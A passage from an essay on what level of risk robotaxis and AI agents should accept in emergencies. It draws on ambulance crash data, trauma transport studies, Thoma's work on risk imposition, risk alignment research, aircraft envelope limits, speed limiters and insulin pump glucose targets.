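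Marques-Baptista, Ohman-Strickland and colleagues (2010) found a larger saving of 2.6 minutes in *Utilization of Warning Lights and Siren Based on Hospital Time-Critical Interventions*. But only five of their 112 patients received time-critical treatment in hospital, and none of the five received it within the minutes saved. The saving could still have helped those five, because a patient who arrives 2.6 minutes sooner may be treated 2.6 minutes sooner, even after a 20-minute wait. For the other 107, it probably made no difference to anything urgent.

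Crews also hurry on the way to patients. Jarvis, Hamilton and colleagues (2021), in *Using Red Lights and Sirens for Emergency Ambulance Response*, studied almost six million responses to 911 calls in the United States. Crews used lights and sirens for about 86% of them but performed a potentially life-saving treatment in only 6.9%. The 6.9% leaves out people whose lives depended on treatment in hospital, such as many heart attack patients, and includes some for whom a few minutes made no difference. Some unnecessary haste is reasonable because dispatchers cannot know in advance which callers will need help at once. But crews used lights and sirens more than 12 times as often as they performed a potentially life-saving treatment, which suggests that much of the unnecessary haste is unreasonable.

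Haste also makes crashes more likely. Watanabe, Patterson and colleagues (2019) used national records of 19 million responses to 911 calls in 2016 for *Is Use of Warning Lights and Sirens Associated With Increased Risk of Ambulance Crashes?*

| Part of the trip | Crashes per 100,000 without lights and sirens | Crashes per 100,000 with them | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
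| To the patient | 4.6 | 5.4 | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9) |
| To the hospital | 7.0 | 17.1 | 2.9 (2.2 to 3.9) |

An odds ratio of 2.9 means that the odds of a crash were almost three times as high with lights and sirens, after Watanabe and colleagues adjusted for other recorded differences. Unrecorded differences could still affect the result. For example, crews may turn on the siren more often in heavy traffic, which would make sirens look more dangerous than they are.

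These figures can be used in the earlier test of whether speeding saves lives. On the way to hospital, lights and sirens were associated with about ten extra crashes per 100,000 trips. If one ambulance crash in 100 kills somebody (an invented figure), the added risk is about one death per million trips. On the rough figures used earlier, saving 2.6 minutes for a patient who is certainly having a heart attack would prevent about one death per 1,600 trips, so using lights and sirens is easily worth the risk. For a patient with a broken arm, saving the same time would prevent about one death per 1.15 million trips, so using them would cause slightly more deaths than it prevented, even without counting injuries.

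So the road evidence supports hurrying for only a few patients. It also comes from trained drivers in vehicles that other people can see and hear coming. Neither the husband nor a robotaxi has a siren, so the cyclist at the next junction would get no warning.

### Gunshot victims who arrive by car

Minutes clearly matter for some conditions, such as cardiac arrest and heavy bleeding inside the chest or abdomen, which needs a surgeon. For bleeding, some evidence even supports untrained people driving the patient to hospital.

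*Association of Prehospital Mode of Transport With Mortality in Penetrating Trauma* (Wandling, Nathens and colleagues, 2018) compared 103,029 American patients with gunshot or stab wounds who reached a trauma centre by private vehicle or by ambulance. The death rate was 2.2% for those who came by private vehicle and 11.6% for those who came by ambulance. Among gunshot victims, the rates were 4.5% and 19.3%.

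Most of that gap probably reflects who travels by car. Someone with a knife wound in the arm can walk to a friend's car, but someone who has collapsed with a bullet in the chest is more likely to wait for an ambulance. The unadjusted odds ratio for death with private vehicles was about 0.17. It rose to 0.38 when Wandling and colleagues adjusted for injury severity and other differences, so the factors they could measure accounted for much of the apparent advantage. Unmeasured factors might account for more. People who died in the car might also be missing from the hospital's records, but so might patients whom ambulance crews pronounced dead at the scene.

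Philadelphia offers a fairer comparison, because police officers there often take gunshot and stabbing victims to hospital. Band, Salhi and colleagues (2014) compared about 4,100 patients who arrived by police car or by ambulance. After adjustment, the odds of death were 22% lower for those in police cars, but the confidence interval just included no difference. Going straight to hospital with almost no medical care on the way was therefore not clearly worse than waiting for paramedics.

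Neither study can justify speeding. Wandling and colleagues did not know how fast anyone drove. A private car can save time because it is already there and nobody stops to put in a drip. It keeps both advantages at the speed limit. A robotaxi that changes course for the nearest trauma centre and drives there at 40 mph would copy the most useful part of what these friends and relatives did. In a cardiac arrest, the car should stop instead.

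### Which human judgement to copy

A developer who wants a machine to show human judgement could mean what people do under pressure, what they endorse when they have time to think, or what trained professionals do under a protocol. These can conflict even in one person. The pilot who let a patient's condition influence a flight later thought doing so was a mistake.

The case for copying what people do under pressure is weak. A car that learned from ambulance crews, as some driving software learns from recordings of human drivers, would hurry on most of its emergency trips. It would also pick up differences that have little to do with the patient. *Introducing an on-site Helicopter Emergency Medical Service (HEMS) physician* describes seven Norwegian doctors who worked both on a helicopter and in the centre that dispatched it. All seven turned down a larger share of requests as medically unnecessary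 when they were in the dispatch centre, by 12.6 percentage points overall. They may have had better information there, but software that learned from these doctors would acquire a different threshold depending on where they were working. The trauma studies are the best evidence for ordinary people's instincts, and they support leaving at once more than driving fast.

There is less evidence about what people endorse on reflection. Blinding is a good example, since operators who had time to think decided that their pilots would choose better with less information. The English judges' test of necessity is another, but it allows the drive to hospital on a remote road. So careful reflection can lead to either a firm limit or an exception. Pilots and judges are also a narrow group. None of the ambulance studies asked patients or other road users how much danger they would accept to save three minutes.

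Professional protocols have the most evidence behind them, but they differ in how they use information about the patient's condition. *The mission characteristics of a newly implemented rural helicopter emergency medical service* describes a Swedish service where a doctor decides whether to launch, using the pilot's and another crew member's assessment of the weather and logistics. Medical need counts in that decision, whereas American guidance keeps information about it from the pilot. It is hard to say which arrangement saves more lives without comparing crash rates and what happened to the patients who did not fly.

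Under both protocols, somebody assesses the danger as a separate task. Kurt Skultin, an FAA inspector and former air ambulance pilot, says in the FAA's *Fast-Paced Flights, High-Stake Decisions* that the American risk analysis formalises what many experienced pilots already did by instinct. Pilots often have less than ten minutes for the analysis, in the middle of the night and with no other pilot in the cockpit. Connell and Reynard doubted that a pilot could really be isolated from medical decisions when anxious staff were conveying urgency.

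A developer could build the part of a car that estimates the chance of a crash so that it receives no information about the passenger, and her chest pain could not affect the estimate. That would remove the main American reason for hiding a patient's condition from the pilot, which is that knowing it distorts the pilot's view of the danger. The developer could then follow the American model and keep the risk limit fixed, or follow the Swedish model and let a separate estimate of medical need raise it. The Swedish model seems better in principle, because a heart attack justifies more risk than a broken arm. But in Sweden a specialist doctor estimates the need and can ask the caller for more information, and a car that diagnosed its passenger badly would be safer with the fixed limit.

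## Whose attitude to risk should the machine follow?

The husband who speeds to hospital chooses how much risk to take on one trip, while a developer chooses for a whole fleet. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that this difference in scale can change how much risk a machine should take, even if the husband and the developer agree on the odds of a crash and the value of a life.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) treats a machine that makes morally significant choices but bears no responsibility itself as a **moral proxy** for a person or group. It is often unclear whom the machine represents, which Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. The machine might represent a "low-level" agent, who would otherwise have faced the choice, such as the driver of one car, or a "high-level" agent, such as a designer or regulator, who controls the behavior of many machines.

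### One rescue or a hundred

In Thoma's main example, an automated rescue centre has one team and two accidents. If it sends the team to Accident 1, one person will certainly live. If it sends the team to Accident 2, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Everything else is equal, and every life counts the same.

Responding to Accident 2 saves 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral centre would always choose it. Thoma thinks many people would choose Accident 1, even with time to reflect, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who disagree, she lowers the chance of saving the three to 34%. The average is then 1.02 people, so a risk-neutral centre would still choose Accident 2.

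A person who chooses Accident 1 is being cautious about risk itself, which Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion. Somebody who takes a sure £100 over a 50% chance of £300 may do so because they find the first £100 more useful than the next £200. That explanation doesn't apply to the rescue centre, because the third life is worth as much as the first.

Now suppose a designer must make the same choice for 100 of these cases at once, and the outcome of each rescue is independent of the others. Always choosing Accident 1 saves 100 people. Insisting on that sure rescue now looks unreasonable, because always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts its chance of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5% (it is about one in 2,300).

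Her other example is a car that approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in a car coming up behind. Thoma expects many drivers to stay in the lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. But across 100,000 such encounters, staying in the lane would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200, and it is very unlikely that changing lanes would kill more people than staying.

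So a machine that stands in for one driver should sometimes take the cautious option, while a machine that stands in for the designer should choose the option with the best average outcome. Engineers mostly build the second kind already, since they design machines to maximize an average score, although planners that use CVaR are an exception. Thoma complains that these engineers have taken a side in a moral dispute without noticing.

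### Why the standard theory does not pick a side

In expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, each outcome has a number called its utility, and the rational option is the one with the highest average utility. An old puzzle about betting shows why we cannot use this theory to determine whether the cautious driver or the bold designer has made a mistake.

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would gladly take 100 such bets. He would almost certainly come out ahead over 100 bets, because he would need to call only 34 tosses correctly.

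Samuelson proved that the two answers conflict if the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the series. After 99 bets, he would refuse the last one whatever he had won or lost, so he must prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, he must prefer 98 bets to 99, and so on down to no bets at all.

The proof also applies to the rescue centre. Anyone who would choose the sure rescue, however many people the team had already saved, must also prefer 100 sure rescues to 100 gambles. A person who wants the sure rescue once but the gamble 100 times therefore has to give up one of these preferences. The theory requires only consistency, so the person could either accept the single gamble or refuse the hundred. Thoma makes this point in the abstract of a Global Priorities Institute seminar, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, and concludes that regulators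 face a dilemma. With machines, there may be no inconsistent person to correct, because the designer always decides for more than one case, while the driver never faces 100 choices.

The conflict is also narrower than it appears. Samuelson warned that someone who would accept single bets once he was richer might reasonably agree to a long series. Whelan's *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* cites later examples of people who refuse one bet but accept a series without contradicting themselves. Thoma's talk *Risk imposition by artificial agents* uses a square root to illustrate caution about money, and the same function works for lives. If the utility of a rescue is the square root of the number saved, one sure rescue scores 1 and one gamble scores 0.87, but two sure rescues score 1.41 and two gambles score 1.48. Someone with this utility function would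 therefore refuse one gamble and accept two. The drawback is that the second life adds only 0.41 to the score, although all lives were supposed to count the same.

Other theories avoid that drawback. *The Law of Large Numbers and the Attractiveness of Compound Gambles* (Chew and Epstein, 1988) showed that theories more general than expected utility allow a person to refuse one gamble at any level of wealth and still accept many. The best-known recent version is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which shrinks the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, for example by squaring it. A 50% chance of saving three people then counts as 25%, so the gamble is worth 0.75 lives, and a cautious person refuses it in favor of one sure rescue. Two gambles are worth about 1.9 lives, still less than two sure rescues, but three are worth about 3.1, more than three sure rescues.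 On this theory, a driver and a designer could have the same attitude to risk and still want different things from the machine.

### How far the argument applies to a fleet

Thoma assumes the 100 rescues are independent. Cars that run the same software often don't behave independently, as the San Francisco blackout showed. Suppose success at Accident 2 depends on one fact common to all 100 rescues, such as whether the centre's software reads its cameras correctly. Always gambling would then save either 300 people or nobody, with equal probability. The designer would have as much reason for caution as someone making a single choice, and perhaps more.

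When the advantage is small, the argument also holds only over many rescues. In the version with a 34% chance, a designer who always gambled would have a 46% chance of saving fewer than 100 people in 100 rescues. The chance of doing worse than the sure option would fall below 0.5% only after roughly 33,000 rescues.

Drives to hospital are even rarer. Based on the earlier figures for heart attacks, an operator the size of Waymo would need almost 36 years to be 99.5% sure that speeding had saved at least one person.

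An operator could answer that its cars make millions of other risky choices, and that following the average will give good results across all of them. Thoma (2019) argued something similar about individuals in *Risk aversion and the long run*. She claimed that if rational people judge whole courses of action instead of single choices, Buchak's theory recommends roughly what expected utility theory does. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that there are many exceptions, including decisions with especially high stakes and decisions near the end of life. Driving a dying spouse to hospital is a high-stakes decision for the husband, and the comparable decision for an operator is whether to install software that might fail in every car on the same day.

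Another reply is that the two perspectives would agree in practice, because individual users would want a common rule. This is sometimes true. If every car owner picks a selfish setting, everyone may be worse off than under a shared altruistic one, so they all have a reason to accept the shared setting. But Thoma designed her examples to make each machine's choice independent of the others, so a cautious coordinator who has to send the team to Accident 2 gets nothing in return from the other 99 rescues.

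A reader of a shorter version that Thoma wrote for the London School of Economics raised a different objection, that if a reasonable person could choose either accident, the designer can't decide between them by asking what a reasonable person would choose. The designer could let each user decide, or follow a rule for choosing on behalf of people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, but would still need an argument for either approach.

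Thoma finds considerations on both sides. People reasonably disagree about risk, so there is a case for companies and governments staying neutral and leaving the choice to individuals. Users are also more closely involved, since they decide to use the machine and have to live with the memory of a crash. On the other hand, designers decide thousands of cases at once, and a designer who copied individual caution would have to ignore deaths that the design was almost certain to cause. Luck also partly determines which user's car meets a stumbling pedestrian, which is a reason to hold the company responsible instead of the user.

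Sharing the decision does not avoid the problem, because people negotiating a rule must first agree on whether they are discussing one rescue or 100. Thoma leaves that choice open and says it may depend on the context.

The choice of proxy makes little difference for the woman with chest pain. If she cares only about surviving the trip, the only outcomes that matter are life and death, so however cautious she is, she will prefer the speed that gives her the lower chance of dying. A risk-neutral machine would choose the same speed. Caution can make a difference when other people's lives are also at stake, as in a crash that kills both her and a cyclist. But on the earlier figures, when speeding is her best option, it prevents about 1,000 deaths for each one it adds. She would have to give a death in a crash about 1,000 times the weight of a death from a heart attack before she preferred 40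 mph. For a broken arm, the ratio is only about 1.4, so even mild caution would change the choice of speed.

### Copying the user or offering a few fixed profiles

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) considers the same question for AI agents that book flights, invest savings or send emails. It describes two models. A **proxy agent** represents its user, as a lawyer or a personal assistant does, and copies the user's attitude to risk. With an **off-the-shelf tool**, the developer sets the attitude to risk, and the user can at most choose from a few options.

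Their example of a menu comes from the American broker Charles Schwab, which offers conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios. From 1970 to 2014, the aggressive portfolio would have grown fastest, at 10% a year, but would at worst have lost 44% of its value, compared with 14% for the conservative one. Customers can compare these figures without knowing any theory of risk. The experts who designed the menu ruled out the extremes, so no portfolio is all stocks or all bonds.

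The choice between the models depends partly on why a person's attitude to risk matters. If an adviser secretly stakes a cautious saver's entire pension on a risky bet and wins, whether the saver has been harmed depends on the reason for the caution. If caution is just a way to have money in old age, the saver has lost nothing, which favours the tool model. But if the saver minds the gambling itself, the adviser has done harm even though the bet paid off, and this favours the proxy model.

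Developers can also combine the two, for instance by copying users only within limits. Clatterbuck and colleagues use driving to show why limits are necessary. Much of the variation in how cautiously people drive is acceptable, but the researchers think it would be wrong to build a car that copied somebody who liked to drive 30 mph over the speed limit. They are less sure about 15 mph over. The drive to hospital, at 20 mph over, falls between the two, but the reason for speeding is an illness, not a taste for speed.

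### Measuring how much risk a person will take

A proxy agent needs a measure of its user's attitude to risk, which economists have spent decades trying to develop. In a well-known 2002 experiment by Holt and Laury, people worked down a list of ten choices between two lotteries. The safer lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in each lottery rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier lottery at the fifth row, and a cautious person switches later. Between 56% and 81% of participants were cautious, depending on the stakes and whether the money was real.

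Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on this method, though it appears precise. People were more cautious with real money than with imaginary money, especially when the stakes were high, so they had not predicted their own behaviour well. Results also vary by method. People are more cautious when selling a lottery ticket than when buying one, and a person who ranks among the most cautious under one method may not under another. Software that learned from such answers could fit the quirks of the questionnaire.

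Asking people how willing they are to take risks is much cruder than having them choose between lotteries, but it works better. Dohmen and colleagues asked roughly 22,000 Germans to rate their willingness from 0 to 10, and the answers were a fairly reliable guide to their overall willingness to take risks. So were reports of smoking and traffic offences, which also predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore trust general self-reports more than lottery choices. They also value records of what people have done, because an agent that invests money can learn from past investment decisions.

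For a passenger in an emergency, both kinds of evidence are limited. Dohmen and colleagues found correlations of about 0.5 between people's attitudes to risk in different areas of life, including driving, health and money, so answers about one area account for only about a quarter of the variation in answers about another. Almost nobody has had a heart attack in a car before, so there is rarely any past behaviour in that situation to go on.

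Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using the 0-to-10 question to sort users into five broad classes and giving each class an agent with a matching risk profile. For an international flight, the agent for people who answer 0 or 1 would get them to the airport six hours early, and the agent for people who answer 9 or 10 would allow one hour. Each agent could then learn from its user's choices, but only within one area, so that taking risks with investments would not lead to riskier medical decisions. They say the scheme needs more research, but they expect it to do better than software that relies on learning alone.

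Later work suggests that giving a machine a chosen attitude to risk is technically manageable, at least for language models. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compared three ways of changing a model's attitude. Further training worked well. Instructions in the prompt moved the attitude in the right direction but not by a controlled amount, and examples in the prompt produced unstable results. So a developer who knows a user's attitude to risk can probably train a model to match it, but finding out what that attitude is remains harder.

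### What developers owe their users

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a developer shares responsibility for what its agents do and therefore has a duty of care. A developer that never tests how an agent behaves under different attitudes to risk is negligent, and one that knows an agent takes unreasonable risks and releases it anyway is reckless. They want developers to publish track records that ordinary users can compare, such as the share of flights missed under each attitude to risk, and to state which losses they will take responsibility for.

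For a robotaxi company, such a record would have to cover medical emergencies as well as crashes.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn developers against asking for the user's approval at the last second just to escape blame. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, yet prosecutors charged only the test driver. Real approval requires time and information, and a passenger in severe pain may have neither. A button marked "drive faster" would shift some of the blame to her without giving her a real choice.

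Developers often have to choose for people whose attitudes to risk they do not know. Buchak argues that they should then assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, the seat belts in a shared car are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off anyway, but can fix the belts and arrive late without permission, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

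Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule takes account of exposure to a loss but not of a missed chance to do better. A client whose adviser is too timid can fairly complain about missed returns. The objection is even stronger in the hospital case, because Buchak's example depends on lateness being a minor nuisance. When lateness might kill the passenger, driving at 40 mph and driving at 60 mph expose her to different dangers, so the developer cannot choose between them just by being cautious.

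### The cyclist's claim

Neither model gives a say to other people at risk, such as a cyclist at the next junction. A proxy agent copies the passenger's attitude to risk, and a menu lets the passenger choose. Thoma sets aside the question of who bears the risk, although she notes that expected utility theory handles it badly. If a machine must harm one of two people, the theory rates picking a victim outright as no worse than tossing a coin, which most people would find fairer. In her talk, Thoma points out that a limit on someone's choices is not usually paternalistic if its purpose is to protect others. A passenger who objects to a speed limit because her safety is her own business overlooks the risk to the cyclist.

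Clatterbuck and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if and only if the exposure belongs to an "equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". The trip that endangers the cyclist need not benefit her, but the system as a whole must, and it must share the risks and benefits fairly. Ordinary traffic arguably meets this condition, since the drivers who endanger her also bring her food and might one day take her to hospital.

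An emergency mode could pass in the same way if any sick person, including the cyclist, could summon a car that had it. It would probably fail if only subscribers could use it, because she would then bear part of the risk for a service she could not get. It might also fail if the danger fell mostly on one neighbourhood. Somebody who cycles past the hospital every morning would meet far more speeding cars than somebody who cycles on the edge of town. An operator could reduce that unfairness by having cars return to the legal limit for the last mile before the hospital.

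Hansson's condition does not supply a number or specify what "advantage" is measured against. The cyclist may be much safer than she would be in a city with no driverless cars, even if a few of them speed. But if the comparison is with the same cars without an emergency mode, she gains only if she might need the mode herself. A company would prefer the first comparison, but the second is better for deciding whether to add the mode.

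Contractualists hold that a rule is justified only if nobody could reasonably reject it. To choose between two rules, they typically compare the strongest individual complaint against each, instead of adding up everybody's gains and losses. They disagree about what counts as a complaint when a rule imposes a risk.

On the *ex ante* view, the strength of a person's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. By the earlier figures, keeping to 40 mph lowers the passenger's chance of surviving by 1 in 2,800, and driving at 60 mph lowers the cyclist's by at most 1 in 2.8 million. The passenger's complaint is at least 1,000 times as strong, so the car should speed.

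This view can give different answers as people learn more. In Thoma's rescue case, before the four victims know who will be in which accident, sending the team to Accident 1 gives each a 25% chance of rescue and sending it to Accident 2 gives each 37.5%, so they would all choose Accident 2. Once the accidents have happened, the person in Accident 1 stands to lose a certain rescue, while each of the others stands to lose only a 50% chance. The person in Accident 1 now has the strongest complaint, so the team should go there, which is also what the cautious coordinator would choose, though for a reason unrelated to caution.

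Similarly, the cyclist could be anyone before the car trip begins. If the car then detects her near the junction and estimates a one in 1,000 chance of killing her at 60 mph, her complaint becomes stronger than the passenger's, and the car should slow down. That seems right, and a careful husband would drive the same way. It is harder to accept that a company may adopt a rule that will almost certainly kill some cyclist eventually because nobody can say in advance which one.

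The *ex post* view avoids this by judging a rule by the people it ends up harming. If cars speed on enough trips, a cyclist will die, and her complaint is that she lost her life, not that she had a one-in-2.8-million chance of losing it. When the trips are errands, a ban on speeding makes each passenger lose three minutes. No passenger's complaint is nearly as strong as hers, and contractualists of this kind do not add the minutes together. But the same argument seems to rule out driving to the shops at 40 mph, since that also kills a bystander sooner or later, and few people would accept a rule that strict.

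In the heart attack case, the *ex post* view produces a near tie. If cars keep to 40 mph on enough trips, a patient will die who would otherwise have lived, and that patient's complaint is as strong as the dead cyclist's. One way to break the tie is to count the people on each side, which favours speeding by about 1,000 to one. Another is to hold that killing a cyclist is worse than failing to save a patient. On its own, that view justifies keeping the car at 40 mph only if killing is more than 1,000 times worse. If 60 mph were 100 times as dangerous as 40 mph, the threshold would fall to 24 times, and some people do think killing is that much worse.

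These views conflict more clearly over the broken arm. A risk-neutral operator would narrowly approve of speeding, and a mildly cautious one would refuse. On the *ex ante* view, speeding would also be narrowly acceptable, as long as the car had not detected a cyclist ahead. On the *ex post* view, the comparison would be between one death and another, as with the heart attack, but the odds would favour speeding by only 1.4 to one, so even a slight preference for not killing would keep the car at 40 mph. Hansson would ask whether the cyclist could get the same ride. A proxy agent without limits would follow the passenger's score from 0 to 10, and it might also speed when she was only late for lunch.

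## Should the person on the spot be able to override the setting?

The simplest way to let a driverless car exceed 40 mph if its passenger has a heart attack is to give them an **override**, a control that sets aside the limit in a particular case. The woman with chest pain could use it to reach hospital three minutes sooner, but a healthy passenger could also use it to avoid being late for lunch. Makers of aircraft, cars and insulin pumps have reached different conclusions about how far to trust the person on the spot.

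### Hard and soft limits in the cockpit

In an Airbus airliner with electronic controls, the pilot's sidestick sends a request to computers, which move the control surfaces. While the system is working normally, the computers apply hard limits and will not bank the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, load it beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity or let it stall, however far the pilot moves the stick. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. If the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can push harder and keep rolling.

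US Airways Flight 1549 is a good case for hard limits. The Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese over New York in January 2009. The captain glided it onto the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. In the last 50 feet he pulled the stick all the way back. The NTSB found that he could do this without risking a stall because the computers were limiting the wing's angle to the air. It also found that the computers had weakened his final commands, so the aircraft did not quite reach the steepest angle it could safely have flown.

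China Airlines Flight 006 is a better case for soft limits. In February 1985 this Boeing 747 rolled out of control over the Pacific after one engine lost power. It fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Forces of about 5 g, twice the Airbus limit, bent the wings and broke off parts of the tail, but everyone survived. A computer that held the load to 2.5 g might have left the crew too little height to pull out, although a 67-degree limit on bank might have stopped the aircraft from rolling over.

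Two incidents cannot show which kind of limit saves more aircraft. But a soft limit is easier to justify for a pilot than for a robotaxi passenger. The pilot has trained for emergencies and will probably die too if their judgement is wrong. The flight recorder also stores what the pilot did.

### Speed limiters that drivers can override

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and either warns the driver or eases off the power. This is a soft limit, because the driver can press harder on the accelerator or switch the system off. A husband can therefore exceed the limit to get his wife to hospital, but so can a driver who simply likes speed.

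Some American states are adopting a stricter version for people with a record of dangerous driving. Washington was the second to approve one, according to Axios' *Speed-limiting tech coming for high-risk drivers in Washington* (2025). Drivers who lose their licences for reckless driving and want to drive again right away will have to install a device that keeps the car to the posted limit. The requirement starts in 2029, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ferguson signs bill to require speed-limiting devices for habitual speeders in Washington*. In 2024, 34% of the state's 731 road deaths involved speeding drivers.

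Route Fifty's *Washington to rein in fast drivers with speed limiters* (2025) describes a speed limiter that finds the speed limit by GPS and that the driver can override three times a month. A blog post by Swerve says the overrides are meant for responding to emergencies. The cap limits misuse even if nobody finds out why the driver was speeding. But a driver who has used all three overrides has none left for an emergency, such as a heart attack, later that month.

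Three overrides a month is generous if they are only for emergencies. Suppose a driver uses each one to cover six miles at 60 mph instead of 40. By the earlier estimates, the extra speed causes one death per 2.8 million trips and prevents one death per 1,400 trips on which somebody in the car is having a heart attack. The override saves lives on balance only if at least one use in 2,000 is for a real heart attack with no faster help available. A driver who used all 36 overrides every year would meet that threshold with one such emergency about every 55 years.

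That is not absurd for an ordinary family, but these drivers have lost their licences for dangerous driving, and some would probably go much faster than 60. An override that raised the limit by 20 mph would be safer than one that removed it, and would still save the three minutes.

### Choosing a driving style

Tesla's supervised self-driving software lets drivers choose a profile, which affects things like the car's speed and how readily it changes lanes. A profile is a setting rather than an override, because it stays on until the driver changes it.

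American regulators have objected to some of the driving the profiles allow. In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because some profiles let them roll through certain stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. In October 2025 Tesla introduced a faster profile called "Mad Max", and drivers reported that it exceeded speed limits. NHTSA asked the company for information and said the person behind the wheel remained responsible for obeying traffic laws.

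That answer requires a licensed driver whom the police can fine and who can take over at any moment. Neither is true of a robotaxi passenger. A profile also works poorly for emergencies, because someone who chooses the fastest one in case of a heart attack will also travel that way on ordinary trips.

### Patients who chose their own targets

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm predicts where it is heading, and a pump adjusts the insulin to bring glucose towards a target. The target works much like a risk threshold. Setting it too high makes damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves more likely over many years, while setting it too low makes the user more likely to have hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so far that a person can become confused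 or pass out.

Insulin pump manufacturers have often chosen the target glucose level. Epocrates, a medical reference service, describes 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) as the standard that pump companies set in advance. Before commercial automated systems were available, Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote an algorithm that linked an older pump to a glucose sensor. According to The Hospitalist (2022), they published the code in 2015 so that anyone could build a system and choose their own target.

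Burnside, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested a descendant of that system in CREATE, a randomised trial reported in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*. They assigned 44 patients to the open-source system and 53 to an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor. About half of the 97 were children aged 7 to 15. The main measure was the share of time glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL during the last two weeks of the 24-week trial.

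| Group | Time in range at the start | Time in range at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source automated system | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Pump and sensor without automation | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After adjustment, patients on the automated system spent 14 percentage points more of their time in range (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours and 21 minutes more each day. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of having too little insulin. But the automated group provided only about 20 patient-years of data, so the true rate of either event could have been as high as one per user every seven years.

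The trial shows that a system designed by patients can work well, but not that patients choose better targets than manufacturers, because the comparison group had no automation. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* describes a small British comparison that comes closer to testing this. In it, 30 people with home-built systems spent 78.5% of their time in range, against 68.2% for 38 people using Medtronic's 670G, which had a fixed normal target of 120 mg/dL. But the comparison wasn't randomized, and patients who build their own pump software are probably unusually good at managing diabetes.

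Doctors had reasons for caution as well. An editorial quoted by MedTech Dive warned that open-source systems could be hard to configure and lacked regulatory approval. Soon afterwards, in January 2023, the non-profit Tidepool announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared Tidepool Loop, an app that came out of a patient-led project. Braune, Hussain and Lal (2023), in *The First Regulatory Clearance of an Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm*, point out that anyone can inspect an open-source algorithm, while commercial ones are trade secrets.

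Tidepool Loop lets the user set a glucose target anywhere from 87 to 180 mg/dL and vary it through the day, according to an FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics. The app warns anyone who chooses a value outside 100 to 115. Whatever the target, it suspends insulin if glucose falls below a separate safety limit or is predicted to. A commercial pump called twiist now runs the same algorithm with the same range of targets, as ADCES's *Twiist by Sequel* explains.

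Other manufacturers have moved in the same direction. The first commercial version of Insulet's Omnipod 5 offered targets from 110 to 150 mg/dL, according to *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*. In June 2026 Insulet added a target of 100 mg/dL for American users, which the FDA had cleared six months earlier. Beta Bionics (2026) has asked the FDA to clear a more customisable algorithm. Regulators have also accepted that the right level of risk depends on context. In April 2026 Tandem Diabetes Care announced that the FDA had cleared its system for use in pregnancy, when doctors recommend tighter glucose control.

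The best evidence on what users do with this freedom comes from *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* (Ware, Bergford and colleagues, 2025), which analysed data from 8,604 users of the CamAPS FX app in 11 countries. The app's default target is 105 mg/dL, but users can set a target anywhere from 80 to 198 for each half-hour block. Most targets were moderate, with about 62% of the data coming from targets between 100 and 119 and only 2% from targets below 90.

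Choosing a lower target involved a trade-off. Users with targets below 90 mg/dL spent an average of 81% of their time in range, compared with 72% for those with targets from 100 to 119. But they also typically spent 4.5% of their time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 2.2%, and the recommended maximum is 4%. The groups differed in other ways too, so the target may not explain all of these differences.

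Ware and colleagues found 11 reported episodes of severe hypoglycaemia in more than 500,000 days of use. None occurred with a glucose target below 90 mg/dL, but users spent so little time at those targets that only about 0.3 episodes would be expected at the average rate. Seven of the 11 appeared to follow manual doses of insulin that were too large. A manufacturer could therefore stop users from changing the target and still leave them a more dangerous control, the manual dose.

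Insulin is a favourable case for user control because the user bears nearly all the risk, though there are exceptions. For example, a driver who passes out at the wheel endangers others. Parents also manage the settings for small children, who bear the risk without choosing it. In the group aged 2 to 6, users departed from the default on more than half of days, mostly by choosing higher targets. Higher targets reduce the risk of hypoglycaemia but allow higher glucose, and the child would bear any long-term damage.

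### An "ethical knob" for the passenger

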